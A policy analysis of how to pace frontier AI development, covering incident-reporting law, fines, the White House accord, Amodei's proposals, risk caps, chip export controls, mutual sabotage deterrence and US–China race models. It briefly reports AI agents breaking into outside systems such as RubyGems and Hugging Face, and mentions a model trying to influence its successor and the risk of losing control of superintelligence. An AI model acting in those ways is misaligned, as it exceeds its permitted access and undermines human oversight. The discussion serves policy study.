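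Detection depends largely on companies reporting their own accidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published by LawAI, argues that the European duty to report depends on the definition of a "serious incident", whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. It has not said whether it told the European AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, such as a death or severe damage to property, so a company could argue that a break-in by its AI agents does not count if it did little damage, even though a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe would want to know about it.

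The state laws may not last either. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would stop states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since said in a published explanation that more protective state laws would survive. In Utah, a Republican's AI safety bill passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, accepts that federal law should override state law, but only on the specific safety functions the federal law covers. One national standard would suit a common rule because every developer would face the same limit, but cancelling state audits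 without requiring federal ones would make breaches harder to detect.

### A fine measured against revenue

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in about ten and a half minutes. New York's $3 million for a repeat violation is about half an hour's revenue. Even a company with revenue of $500 million a year earns California's maximum in less than 18 hours. Several violations could add up to more, but a company would have to commit a great many before the total mattered to it.

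The European fine is far larger. Three per cent of $50 billion in annual revenue is $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. If breaking a rule let the developer release a model early and earn extra profit equal to 1 per cent of a year's revenue, or $500 million, the fine would meet the condition for deterring cheating under inspection when the chance of getting caught was above one in three. If the early release were worth 5 per cent, or $2.5 billion, even certain detection would not deter it. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, deterring that release would take a fine of over 20 per cent of revenue.

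The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market, which could do the developer much more harm than the fine. If a quarter of the developer's revenue came from Europe, losing that market for six months would cost it $6.25 billion, about four times the maximum fine. The order would also take away part of what the developer gained by cheating. It would have less effect on a developer that used the model only for its own research.

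### The White House Accord and what followed

The accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long. Each signatory promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary for now. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's analysis it leaves the race as fast as before.

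Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who attended the meeting without signing. The accord covers the leading American developers, but a company that reached the frontier later would have made no commitment. The accord also lets companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no single way of testing, so two companies could pass very different audits.

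Some follow-up came on 4 October, when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models.

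CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the Force and the signatories agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. These dates are an improvement because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor by the new year. A company that has not will have embarrassed itself and the president, but it will face no financial penalty.

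### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published his proposals for a law. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers need to slow down enough to get through the present stretch safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) gives a full account of the five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

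- Companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or testers it has approved, would test and audit models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
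- A much more capable new model could not help to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days, and the agency could extend that period.
- Models would have to meet safety and security standards that rose with their abilities, and the authorities could stop the training or use of any that did not.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for damage caused by its own carelessness. In June, Amodei compared AI to aircraft and asked for a power to block the release of unsafe models. By November he wanted it to cover training and internal use as well, where most existing laws are weakest.

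Of his proposals, the waiting period comes closest to a speed limit. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a control rod, which keeps a reactor from running away. Suppose the first model takes 120 days to build its successor, and each later model works twice as fast as the one before. The steps take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and the total stays under 240 days however many follow. If every model must wait 90 days before it may help build another, no step can be shorter than 90 days, and at most four fit into a year. The wait does not limit how much each step improves the models, and people could still build new models with the help of older ones.

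Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait alone, with an exemption for safety and security work. The wait would allow up to 26 steps a year, so it hardly restrains a company whose training runs take months, but it tests whether the rule is workable. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and adds that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A rule that also bound Google would have spared Anthropic the disadvantage of delaying alone.

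An inspector enforcing a waiting period has to know which model the researchers are using and for what purpose. The exemption for safety work makes this harder, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

### A cap on each company's monthly risk

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four kinds of rule, roughly from the simplest to the most ambitious. The government could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models. It could require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. Requiring publication avoids the problem of telling safety research from other research, because a company that used that compute to make its models more capable would also be helping its competitors. The government could also bar companies from using any model less than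 about nine months old for AI research, a much longer wait than Amodei's.

The AI Futures Project prefers its remaining option, a limit on estimated risk, if the government can carry it out competently. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would average their estimates and could forbid any company to exceed, say, 1 per cent a month. A company could then go faster by making its work safer. This would give it more reason than a fixed limit on compute would to choose a less efficient but safer kind of algorithm, or to withdraw a model it had caught trying to influence its successor.

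A cap of 1 per cent a month on each company's risk is very high. American aviation rules allow a chance of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that could destroy an aircraft. Spread over the hours in a month, the cap allows almost 14,000 times that risk, for a much worse accident. The cap comes from Gan's worked example, in which racing carries a 75 per cent risk and regulation lowers it to about 40 per cent. Three companies, each at 1 per cent a month for 18 months, have a combined risk of 42 per cent. Over 30 months it would be 60 per cent, so a company that slowed down while staying at the cap would add to the total danger. If the dangerous period were longer, the cap would have to be stricter.

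It would also be extremely hard to tell whether the assessors were right. A company with a true risk of 1 per cent a month has an 89 per cent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and a company with a tenth of that risk has a 99 per cent chance. A year without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence of which risk a company carries. A single assessor can also decide the result. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 5 per cent, the average is 1.9 and the company must slow down, although two of the three think it is well within the limit.

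The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute treat everyone alike and are easier to check. In his study of risk ceilings, Gan explains that limits on compute fix the dates of progress but leave the level of risk uncertain, whereas a risk cap fixes the level of risk but lets the delay grow. In his illustrative scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger of the final model 57-fold to meet the cap. If that research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet the cap without delaying progress by more than a year.

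### Who gains from the rules

The usual objection to such laws is that only large companies can afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised it in criticizing Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would let incumbents write the law and then shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

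Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's proposals from the opposite side. He believes that Amodei is sincere but says every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic. In his view, the company wants the government to require the tests and audits it already does, and will revise them whenever they get in its way. Unless the government requires embedded evaluators and can impose heavy fines, he expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's misleading accounts. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate.

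Proposed laws use thresholds to try to avoid burdening small companies. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no customers, which California's revenue test misses. However, Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden.

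Thresholds spare most start-ups, but not a challenger that is about to become a serious rival. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 4 per cent of revenue from a company that has just reached $500 million, and 0.04 per cent from one with $50 billion. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by charging the largest companies for the audits of the rest. A speed limit, by contrast, restrains whoever has the newest model, while companies further behind can keep catching up until they reach the limit themselves. Karpf's complaint therefore fits Amodei's audits better than his waiting period, which came two months later. A company that was ahead when the limit took effect might still like it if it expected nobody to overtake it afterwards.

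Companies often profit from rules that also benefit the public, so who controls a rule matters more than the proposer's motive. Karpf wants public authorities to enforce the rules, and agrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, that the agency could already be much more aggressive. An agency could meet most of his objections to embedded evaluators by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on the industry, and barring them from joining companies they had inspected. This would not address the concerns of Le Pogam, who distrusts the regulator. Amodei's June essay offers some protection against abuse because it limits the power to block models to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes these risks worse.

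### Enforcement so far

The most prominent enforcement action is an FTC investigation of several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which an official confirmed at the end of September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and that the agency will probably demand documents and testimony from executives. It was opened by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who accused the developers of moat-digging. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

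The FTC can act without a new AI law, because a company that makes false claims about its safety work may be deceiving its customers. This could give the White House Accord some indirect force. A company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor would risk an FTC case, although one that openly withdrew from the accord probably would not. The agency has also made companies delete AI models built on improperly obtained data, which would hurt a developer more than a small fine.

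The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It usually obtains an order restricting the company's conduct, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it, about 9 per cent of its revenue for the previous year. That is about three times the maximum share of revenue that the provider of a general-purpose model can be fined under the EU's AI Act, but the penalty came seven years after the order.

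## Restraint between rival states

Facebook paid its $5 billion penalty because American authorities could force it to. Nobody can do the same to the United States or China, since each can veto any action against it in the United Nations Security Council. A domestic law reduces the benefit of racing by the expected penalty *X*. Between states, *X* is zero unless a rival imposes a penalty, which usually harms the rival too.

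A state can try to restrain a rival by withholding something the rival needs, racing if the rival races, or threatening to damage the rival's AI project. A threat works only if the rival believes the state would still find it worthwhile to carry out when the time came. The threat to race is easy to believe, as in the repeated game, but carrying it out makes the danger worse.

### Withholding chips

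The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to slow China's development of AI, especially for military use. These controls are a poor way to enforce restraint because they apply however fast or carefully China develops AI, so they give China no reason to slow down. They may still lengthen the American lead.

Chinese executives have said the shortage of chips hurts their companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited computing resources the company's most severe problem. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the chip bans. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage partly to US export controls and partly to a lack of capital. The average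 seven-month gap between American and Chinese models therefore does not measure the effect of the controls alone.

Chinese companies have had two ways around the controls: smuggling chips and renting them in a third country. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes allegations that intermediaries moved $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to China. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would be about 62,500 chips. Renting lets a company train models on American hardware without importing any.

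A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies based in China and other restricted countries from renting advanced AI chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide such a company with more than a set amount of computing power. If the data centre will not provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of outside estimates of the number used to train GPT-4.

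The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would be enough to serve customers but not to train one very large model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if they report their shipments.

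Direct sales continue under licence. The H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get this way, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. Within the American government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November President Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own.

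If China succeeds in replacing foreign chips with its own, the United States will lose most of what it can threaten to withhold. Inspectors would also lose the foreign sales records that help them count China's chips, and would depend on records from Chinese factories instead.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Sabotage could stop a rival that no longer needs American chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using sabotage as a deterrent. They called the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

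Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each state watch the other through spies, satellites and hacking, looking above all for a project in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself with little human involvement. Each state also makes clear that it would sabotage such a project and how far it would go. If the rival continues, the state begins with covert action, such as having hackers or insiders spoil a training run. It can then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. If both sides expect this, neither should try to gain a decisive advantage, because the attempt would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers have said so.

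Rendall and colleagues cite several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. One difficulty is that a sudden acceleration in a company's research is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. METR needed 11 weeks and inside access to estimate the acceleration at Anthropic. A state might therefore act too late, or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, that large data centres are hard to hide, and that states could later add AI-assisted inspections. Their answer is stronger for large training runs than for a new algorithm known to a few people.

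The risk of escalation is a stronger reason not to sabotage a rival's project. Suppose a state thinks the project has a 10 per cent chance of producing a decisive advantage, and that sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this. Sabotage then lowers the chance of a decisive advantage by 5 percentage points. If the state considers war as bad as domination by its rival, sabotage is worthwhile only if it carries less than a 5 per cent risk of war. A deniable cyberattack might be that safe, but a missile strike on a nuclear power probably would not. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They add that a state might take the risk if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

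Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce the danger by making the stages of escalation clear in advance and by building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill few people. These measures would help keep a limited attack from escalating, but they might also make an attack more tempting, since the attacker would expect a milder response.

A developer can also spread its computing over many sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere, so that losing one building delays it by only weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hidden or fortified data centres take years to build, which gives rivals time to notice and act. Rivals could also corrupt code or training data, which would do damage wherever the chips are. But after the first attack the developer would search for intruders and tighten its security, so the attacker might have to keep finding new ways in. Sabotage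 would then delay a project by an unpredictable amount, which may be enough to discourage a reckless rush but not to enforce a fixed limit for years.

### Whether a state gains by racing

Deterrence would matter less if racing were not worthwhile. The case for racing is that whoever builds superintelligence first will have everyone else at its mercy, so a state that cares about its survival has to be first, even at some risk.

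Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it does not build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds one, as the lower risk. This reasoning depends on American restraint having no effect on China's choice. If that restraint, perhaps as part of an agreement, lowered the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, the United States would be safer holding back.

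Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that racing to build it is then self-defeating. If rivals can steal the research, they will keep up and the project gains little; if they cannot, they have reason to attack before it is finished. To avoid both outcomes, the leading state needs rivals who do not understand what is at stake, do not know how close it is to success, or think they may win themselves. But if rivals do not understand the stakes, there is no reason to race. Hiding progress from them requires secrecy that would be very hard to keep, and they will think they may win only if the race is so close that it leaves no time for safety.

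A state that avoided war would still have to control the system it had built. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers. A sudden jump in ability makes a decisive advantage likely, but it also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. If the state did keep control, the few people in command would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well, which could end the democracy that American advocates of racing want to protect.

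Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps the 0 and the 2, but their explanation requires this order.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A state should therefore hold back if *p* is above 1/9. With these payoffs, even an inspection system that often missed breaches could sustain an agreement.

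Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing to people who expect one sudden leap to total dominance. It is less convincing to a government that wants a lasting but limited advantage, such as better cyberweapons, and expects neither a preventive attack nor a loss of control. They also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so that inspectors would see few other secrets. By 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were selling their models to the public and to armed forces, which makes the two much harder to distinguish.

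### When both sides would rather stop

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate how much two states must fear a catastrophe before they prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

In their model, one state leads the other by Δ. If both states race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is

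*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. With σ at 0.1, the leader's chance is 50 per cent if the states are level, 73 per cent if Δ is 0.1 and 88 per cent if Δ is 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds, from 50 to 82 per cent if the two are level. But a victory won by racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A victory won by a state that pauses carries none.

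Each state values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe at −*C*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, a state gets nothing from a rival's safe win, and when *W* is 0, it gets as much as from its own.

If two states are evenly matched, *W* = 1 and one pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 to the other. Racing is worth 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or 0.695 − 0.123*C*, which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above 1.6. For both to prefer a mutual pause, each must therefore consider a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, with subjection counted as zero. If the rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above 8.9.

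With σ at 0.1, both states prefer to stop, provided that the other does, when

*C* ≥ 5.18*WP* − 1.

This is the follower's condition. The leader's condition is easier to meet because the leader expects to win anyway. The full results for *W* = 1 follow.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
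| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

When either outcome is possible, the states need to trust each other, and an agreement with inspections could determine which one they reach. Trust does not help when the leader would pause alone, because the follower sees the leader's caution as a chance to overtake.

Stopping is easier when victory is worth less. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the limit for level states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. If the risk of racing were 50 per cent instead of 15, the limit would fall to about zero, and states would stop even if they considered catastrophe no worse than subjection. Katzke and Futerman treat those two outcomes as equally bad, so their conclusion depends on racing being very dangerous.

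The word "pause" is misleading in this model, because two states that pause still build superintelligence. They build it as safely as possible, but somebody always wins, and the leader keeps its full chance of being first. The results therefore apply better to careful joint development than to a ban, under which the leader would give up its expected victory.

Roussel and colleagues think states are becoming more afraid of losing control, and cite open letters, polls and government action since 2023. But Trump revoked one of those actions, President Biden's order on AI safety, in January 2025. The polls were mostly American, and a moratorium also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, but Alibaba has announced a plan to build it and more than $53 billion of investment in AI.

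### The US–China dialogue

The two governments began to talk about these dangers in September 2026, when China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington. They agreed on regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The American statement called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but Beijing kept writing "AI".

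The channel could be valuable because, if a company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the American government had ordered it. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. Neither is simple, as the dispute over the EU's definition of a serious incident shows. A policy of covert sabotage would also make the channel less useful, because neither side could safely believe the other's claim that an attack was an accident.

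Ahead of the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the new understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it. The understanding also does not cover how fast either country may develop AI.

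The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". In September he had been reluctant to accept new guardrails, so this was a real change, but he gave no details or dates. In Shenzhen he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Washington is thus willing to discuss shared dangers and perhaps accept some limits with China, as long as it stays ahead and no international body controls American companies.

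Beijing has been more welcoming in public, though no more specific. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. But Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

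### Staying ahead and reaching agreement

Amodei also wants restraint that keeps the United States ahead. He argues that companies in democracies can pace development "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and that democratic governments should seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. His company, Anthropic, goes further: it has written that democracies must lead in AI, and it credits export controls with helping to preserve their advantage in compute.

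Export controls can help the United States pace AI development at home, because a longer lead over China gives American companies more time for safety work. This alone would be a good reason to keep the controls, even if the government expected no agreement with China.

The same controls make an agreement harder to reach. In the moratorium model, raising the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 88 per cent raises the limit for a joint pause from 1.6 to 3.6, because the follower has more to gain by racing while the leader is careful. To make the follower as willing to stop as an equal rival would be, the leader would have to reduce the winner's advantage, *W*, from 1 to about 0.57. American talk of "robust military superiority" encourages China to expect the opposite. An agreement that froze both countries at their current positions would also make China's disadvantage permanent, and Beijing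 could reasonably suspect that this was the purpose.

A narrow lead also causes trouble. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Some American officials may conclude that China will accept limits only once it gives up hope of winning. In the model, however, a follower races even when its chance of winning is 12 per cent, unless it greatly fears catastrophe, so there is little support for that idea.

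The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins everything. If the advantage is smaller than that, the United States is giving up trust to prevent only a partial defeat. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's order of priorities and argues that risks on the scale he describes require rules that cover everyone. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept such a body soon.

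Washington could make its chip export controls conditional. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, would have the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules. If China could buy better chips by admitting inspectors and keeping to an agreed pace, and would lose access to them by cheating, it would have a new reason not to race. Washington would have to trust the inspectors, because chips already delivered would keep working after a breach. It would also have to make the offer before China's own chips were good enough for China to refuse.
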